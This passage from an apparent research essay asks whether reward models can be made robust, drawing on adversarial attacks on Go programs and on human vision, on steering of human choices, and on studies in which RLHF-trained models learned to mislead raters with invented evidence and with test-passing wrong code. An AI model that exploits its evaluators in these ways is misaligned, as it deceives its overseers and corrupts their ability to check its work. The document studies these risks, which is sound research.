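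A limited literature search in October 2026 found no adversarial tests of KataGo networks newer than May 2024. The developer began releasing larger networks that month, and these might be more robust. In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie claimed that people could beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His description resembles the 2022 attack, but it is a livestream remark, not a test of a current program.

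Strong programs in other games can also lack robustness. In a digital card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that programs closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, though with only one training run per program. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) used Connect Four and Chomp, where every move can be checked against an exact solution. Programs trained by self-play became strong but still made early mistakes that gave up winning positions.

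### Superhuman play without robustness

KataGo shows that outperforming people on average doesn't make a system robust. It was superhuman by a wide margin in a game that rewards withstanding opponents, yet it made mistakes that amateurs avoid. If KataGo doesn't count as superhuman because people can beat it, then robustness is part of the definition of "superhuman", and developers would have to test for it before calling a system superhuman.

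Despite this case, a robust Go program is possible in principle. The rule against repeating positions means that every game ends, so one could work backwards from all final positions to find the correct value of every earlier one. A program with these values would have no adversarial inputs. The calculation is hopeless on a full board because Go has roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions. But KataGo's lead developer considers the game "tentatively" solved on an 8 by 8 board, and the characteristic attacks worked only on boards of 11 by 11 or larger.

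Wang and colleagues say that KataGo "must have weak spots" because nobody can compute perfect play. This is a good argument that KataGo must make errors, but it doesn't explain a mistake as crude as the ring. An amateur can defend against the ring almost every time without playing perfectly, so a program could be far more robust than KataGo and still make errors. Wang and colleagues think that much more adversarial training might make exploiting KataGo take too much computation to be practical. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding ways to generate attacks with less computation, or training against a more varied set of opponents. None of these proposals has yet produced a Go program known to withstand new attacks.

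### What carries over to reward models

Reward models lack two advantages that KataGo has. The rules of Go determined the exact result of every game in the nine rounds of training, whereas a developer who retrains a reward model needs people or another model to identify the bad answers. KataGo can also check a judgement by searching ahead, but most reward models give a score without any search. A reward model that reasons before scoring can spend longer on an answer, but for most questions its reasoning never reaches a result that fixed rules can score. Mathematics problems with known answers and code with reliable tests are closer to Go.

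A policy in training also has more control than the Go attacker because it writes the whole answer. The attacker chooses only half of the moves and must get KataGo to make the fatal ones. The policy also receives the reward model's score as a routine part of training, so it doesn't need special access.

Reward models have other advantages over the Go programs. The Go attackers trained for hundreds or thousands of GPU-days solely to beat a fixed opponent. A policy usually starts as a competent language model, and a drift penalty can keep it close to its starting point. Developers can also stop the training or update the reward model when they notice an exploit. Tseng and colleagues suggest a similar defence for Go, in which the program keeps learning while the attacker trains, but they did not test it. Their results are therefore little help in predicting how well frequent human corrections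 would work. They are more relevant to a developer who retrains a reward model on known exploits, freezes it and then trains a new policy against it for a long time.

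## Whether a reward model can be no more exploitable than its human raters

Unlike the rules of Go, the human raters whose judgements train a reward model make mistakes. A developer might therefore settle for a model that is no easier to fool than its raters. It isn't obvious that a model can meet this standard, or that it would be safe to optimise against if it did.

### Two sources of error

Let $r(y)$ be the reward model's score for an answer $y$, $h(y)$ the score that matches the raters' judgement, and $r^*(y)$ the true value, all on the same scale. The error of the proxy then has two parts:

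$$r(y) - r^*(y) = \underbrace{\big(r(y) - h(y)\big)}_{\text{added by learning}} + \underbrace{\big(h(y) - r^*(y)\big)}_{\text{inherited from raters}}.$$

The high-scoring gibberish described earlier is almost purely a learned error, because any rater would reject it. If raters believe an invented statistic and the model scores the answer as they would, the error is purely inherited. More data and better training can shrink the learned error, but a model that matched the raters on every input would still have all of the inherited error. The two errors can also cancel out, for example if raters overvalue a confident tone and the model gives it less weight than they do.

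If the reward model's score for every answer is within $\varepsilon$ of the raters' score, the model can misjudge the gap between two answers by at most $2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, gibberish that raters place 10 points below a good answer would still score at least 9 points below it. But the error limit has to hold for every answer the policy might give, not just on average.

A weaker condition would also do: the model must not overrate a bad answer, or underrate the best good ones, by more than $\varepsilon$.

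The function $h$ is not fixed, either. It depends on who the raters are, how long they have and which tools they can use.

### Attacks on human vision

The exploitability that a reward model inherits from its raters would matter less if people had no adversarial inputs. Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so researchers have searched for inputs that fool neural networks and then tested them on people.

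Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, attacked ten image classifiers at once. To make the classifiers more like human vision, they added a layer that blurs the picture away from its centre. They altered photographs of cats until the classifiers took them for dogs, and vice versa, and did the same for spiders and snakes, and for broccoli and cabbage. They changed each pixel value by up to 32 of 255 brightness steps, which is visible but small enough that a person with unlimited time generally still sees the original object.

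The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and chose between the two classes. They made more mistakes on these pictures than on control pictures, in which the same alteration was upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants, in which the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points.

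In a further test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "dog". More than half the time, they chose the class the attack aimed at, so the alterations did more than degrade the picture.

Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations for the weaker effect on people with unlimited time. Longer processing may make people more robust, or people with time to think may be too unlike these networks for the attacks to transfer.

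Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used smaller changes of 2 to 16 brightness steps. In one experiment, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same photograph. For example, one copy might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people were asked which looked more like a cat. With changes of 2 steps, people chose the copy altered towards the named class in 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the pictures. Across all four sizes of change, people chose that copy in about 56% of trials on average. They made few errors when they classified single altered pictures, so the attack shifted their preferences slightly without changing what they thought the pictures showed.

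That small shift could still matter for reward models, because raters also compare pairs of similar answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 52% preference corresponds to a lead of 0.08 points. About 2,400 comparisons are enough to distinguish that preference from chance, and preference datasets can be far larger. A reward model could therefore learn a bias too weak for any rater to notice. Nobody has shown that a policy can combine many such biases into a large lead.

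Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects by using adversarially trained networks instead of ordinary ones to search for image changes. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. The changes had a Euclidean size of up to 30, or about 20 brightness steps per pixel value if spread evenly. By the same measure, two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart.

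With the largest changes to the pictures, people no longer named the original animal in about 90% of trials. When the attack targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Changes of the same size generated with an ordinary network had little effect. The results varied little for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, but nobody in the study could examine a picture at length.

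These figures don't necessarily measure mistakes. If a few changes make most people see a frog where there was a dog, "frog" may now be the right label, as with some of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures described earlier. The result shows that a small change to the pixels can abruptly change human judgement. To show that people with unlimited time are wrong about a picture, researchers would need a better source of truth than human labels, as Elsayed and colleagues point out. The same problem arises for any answer whose value only people can judge.

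Some researchers doubt that people and networks share many weaknesses. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often predict how a network would label an adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* replies that the agreement is weak and fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Such weak agreement is a good reason not to measure human robustness with attacks on ordinary networks, but it doesn't show that people would resist attacks designed to fool them.

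### An adversary trained to steer choices

Researchers can search for inputs that exploit people if they first build a model of how people behave. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used a game in which a player repeatedly chooses the left or the right square and learns whether that choice earned a reward. Before each choice, an adversary decides which squares will give a reward. It tries to make the player favour one square, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each.

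1. They trained a network to predict choices, using records of 484 people who had played without this adversary.
2. They trained the adversary against this network by reinforcement learning.
3. They used the finished adversary on 157 new people.

The new players chose the target square in 70% of rounds, though the two squares had equal numbers of rewards. The adversary tended to reward the target when the player was likely to choose it, and the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one.

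It is reasonable to prefer the square that seems to give more reward, so the experiment shows more clearly that people can be steered than that they make errors. Dezfouli and colleagues also report successful attacks in a test of self-restraint and a game about sharing money.

The method resembles training a policy on a reward model. The exploit also worked on people, though less well than on the network, which had chosen the target 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues used a network because training against people directly would have required too many slow interactions. A reward model removes the same obstacle for a policy, which can query it millions of times. So even a perfect imitation of the raters could be easier to exploit in practice than the raters themselves.

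### What happens to raters when a policy trains on their judgements

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) directly tested the error a reward model inherits from its raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They used two tasks with known correct answers, so they could compare the training score, the raters' judgement and the truth.

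In the first task, a policy with 7 billion parameters chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for it. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter policy wrote programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests. The raters judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which.

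For the question task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

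| Task and training reward | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, raters ended up less accurate than random guessing. Raters' approval of the outputs rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. So the average inherited error on the policy's outputs must have grown by roughly those amounts. An exploit that worked only on the reward model would have raised the score without raising approval.

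The trained policy's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and had fewer of the bugs that raters usually look for. Raters used the full three minutes on questions and slightly more time than before on programs, so they weren't putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on the true reward instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled raters far less often. The flaw was therefore in the training signal, not in reinforcement learning itself.

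The programming result also shows that imitating raters well helps little when the raters share a weakness. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with a rater's judgement, almost as high as the 0.63 between two raters, but the policy still learned to write wrong programs that people accepted.

Three minutes is too little time to read the passage in the question task, which would take about a quarter of an hour at 240 words a minute. The results therefore concern hurried raters, as well as small models that are now old. A more capable policy might be right more often, but its mistakes might also be harder to find.

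### Persuasion by current models

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) used much stronger models, though it did not train them against raters. It compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes.

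The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the topics and could win cash prizes. They shifted agreement by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more. About eight hours of practice with a coaching tool built around the AI didn't significantly improve the debaters' results. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for conversations with professional fundraisers.

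The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length. These limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

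The study measured changes in political opinion rather than errors in judging answers, and its participants weren't acting as raters. But if raters also give answers credit for making more claims, true or not, a reward model that imitates them will do the same. The persuasive effect had mostly faded 5 to 10 months later, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would help little in training, since raters usually record their verdict straight after reading.

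The AI models in this study followed instructions to persuade with information, and nobody selected their messages by testing them on people. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI system can write many candidate messages and send the one most likely to persuade. A reward model that imitates raters well could make that selection.

### When the model is worse than its raters, and when it is better

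A reward model is more exploitable than its raters wherever it gives a high score to text they would reject. A rater may also become suspicious after seeing the same odd refusal a hundred times, while a frozen reward model gives the hundredth copy the same score as the first.

A reward model can also be better than any one rater because it learns from many of them. Suppose a trick adds 5 points to a bad answer for one rater in five and nothing for the rest. Averaging the raters' scores reduces this gain to 1 point, and learning from comparisons reduces it further. Between two otherwise equal answers, one rater in five almost always picks the one with the trick and the others choose at random, so it wins about 60% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this to a lead of 0.4 points. Even if one rater in five always picked the answer with the trick, it would lose most comparisons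 with an answer that the others consider 0.6 points better.

The protection is weaker against a policy that combines tricks. If five tricks each fool a different fifth of the raters, an answer that uses all five gains 5 points from every rater.

Weaknesses that all raters share don't average out at all, and the programming task of Wen and colleagues gives a rough idea of how common they are. A single rater's judgement had a correlation of 0.49 with correctness. If two raters agreed only because each was partly tracking the truth, the correlation between them would be about $0.49^2 = 0.24$. The actual figure was 0.63, so they must have made many of the same mistakes. The average of an unlimited number of such raters would have a correlation with correctness of only

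$$\frac{0.49}{\sqrt{0.63}} \approx 0.62.$$

It would approach 1 if the raters' mistakes were independent. Other results also suggest that raters share weaknesses. Training on the two-test reward raised error rates for 90% of the programming raters, and the persuasion study found a significant AI advantage in 45 of 49 subgroups.

A reward model may also fail to learn a human weakness that doesn't show up in its training data. If no answer in the comparisons contains an invented statistic, they don't directly train the model to reward invented statistics, even if every rater would fall for them. But repeated feedback may remove this protection. Once the policy happens to invent a statistic and raters prefer the result, the next version of the reward model learns to reward it. The frequent human feedback that FAR.AI's critics proposed corrects errors that people can see, but it can also train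 the model to reward errors that people are unable to detect.

### More time, better tools and AI assistance

Raters with enough time make far fewer of these mistakes. The correct answers in the question task came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit, so the inherited error there was mainly due to raters judging in a hurry.

But careful judgements in the training data are not enough on their own. The first of the two reward models for the question task also learned from the judgements of people who had no time limit. Training the policy on that model still raised hurried raters' acceptance rate for wrong answers by 24 percentage points. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether unhurried raters would have accepted those answers too.

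Tools help if the policy can't predict how raters will use them. In one example, a wrong program from the trained policy passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. It would have passed three random benchmark tests only about 2% of the time. A wrong program written before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the rater's first test. The trained policy had become better at passing the tests people tend to write and, in this example, worse at passing the others.

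Developers could also give raters less to check. The persuasion study suggests that people have trouble with the number of claims, so shortening answers or having raters judge each claim separately might help as much as giving them extra time. Nobody has tested this on a policy trained against the raters.

AI assistants could check more claims than a person can, for example by criticising an answer or arguing against it. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such help don't test it on subtly misleading errors. They tried a detector that reads a network's internal state. It recognised flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than guessing on programs from the ordinarily trained policy. An assistant is also a learned model, so if its advice changes the raters' verdicts, a policy can gain by misleading it, and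 the assistant's errors become errors in the human judgement.

### Whether matching the raters would be enough

A reward model could be no more exploitable than its raters if it never scored a bad answer the policy can produce much higher than they would, and did not underrate good answers. None of the reward models in the earlier attacks comes close to meeting this condition. A model that met it would still be less safe in practice than its raters, because a policy can search a frozen model for errors far more thoroughly than it can search a group of people.

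Developers could measure how much more exploitable a given model is than its raters. They could search for the model's highest-scoring answers, mix these with good answers and ask raters to compare them without seeing the scores. If the raters reject a bad answer, the model's high score is a learned error. If they accept it but people with much more time and better tools reject it, the error is inherited from the raters. This test would miss errors that even those people can't detect.

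Matching the raters might be enough when ordinary raters can reliably judge what they're asked to, such as whether a text is gibberish or follows a simple instruction. It wasn't enough for the questions and programs that Wen and colleagues studied, where the raters were exploitable too. Matching them would be least reliable for work that people can't check even with plenty of time, which is where developers would most like to rely on a learned score.

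Making a reward model imitate its raters more closely also has a drawback when the raters are easy to mislead. When a policy exploits an error that the raters don't share, its answers look wrong to people, so developers can notice the problem and stop the training. If the only errors left to exploit are ones the reward model inherited from its raters, the answers look good to the same kind of people who would have to notice the problem.
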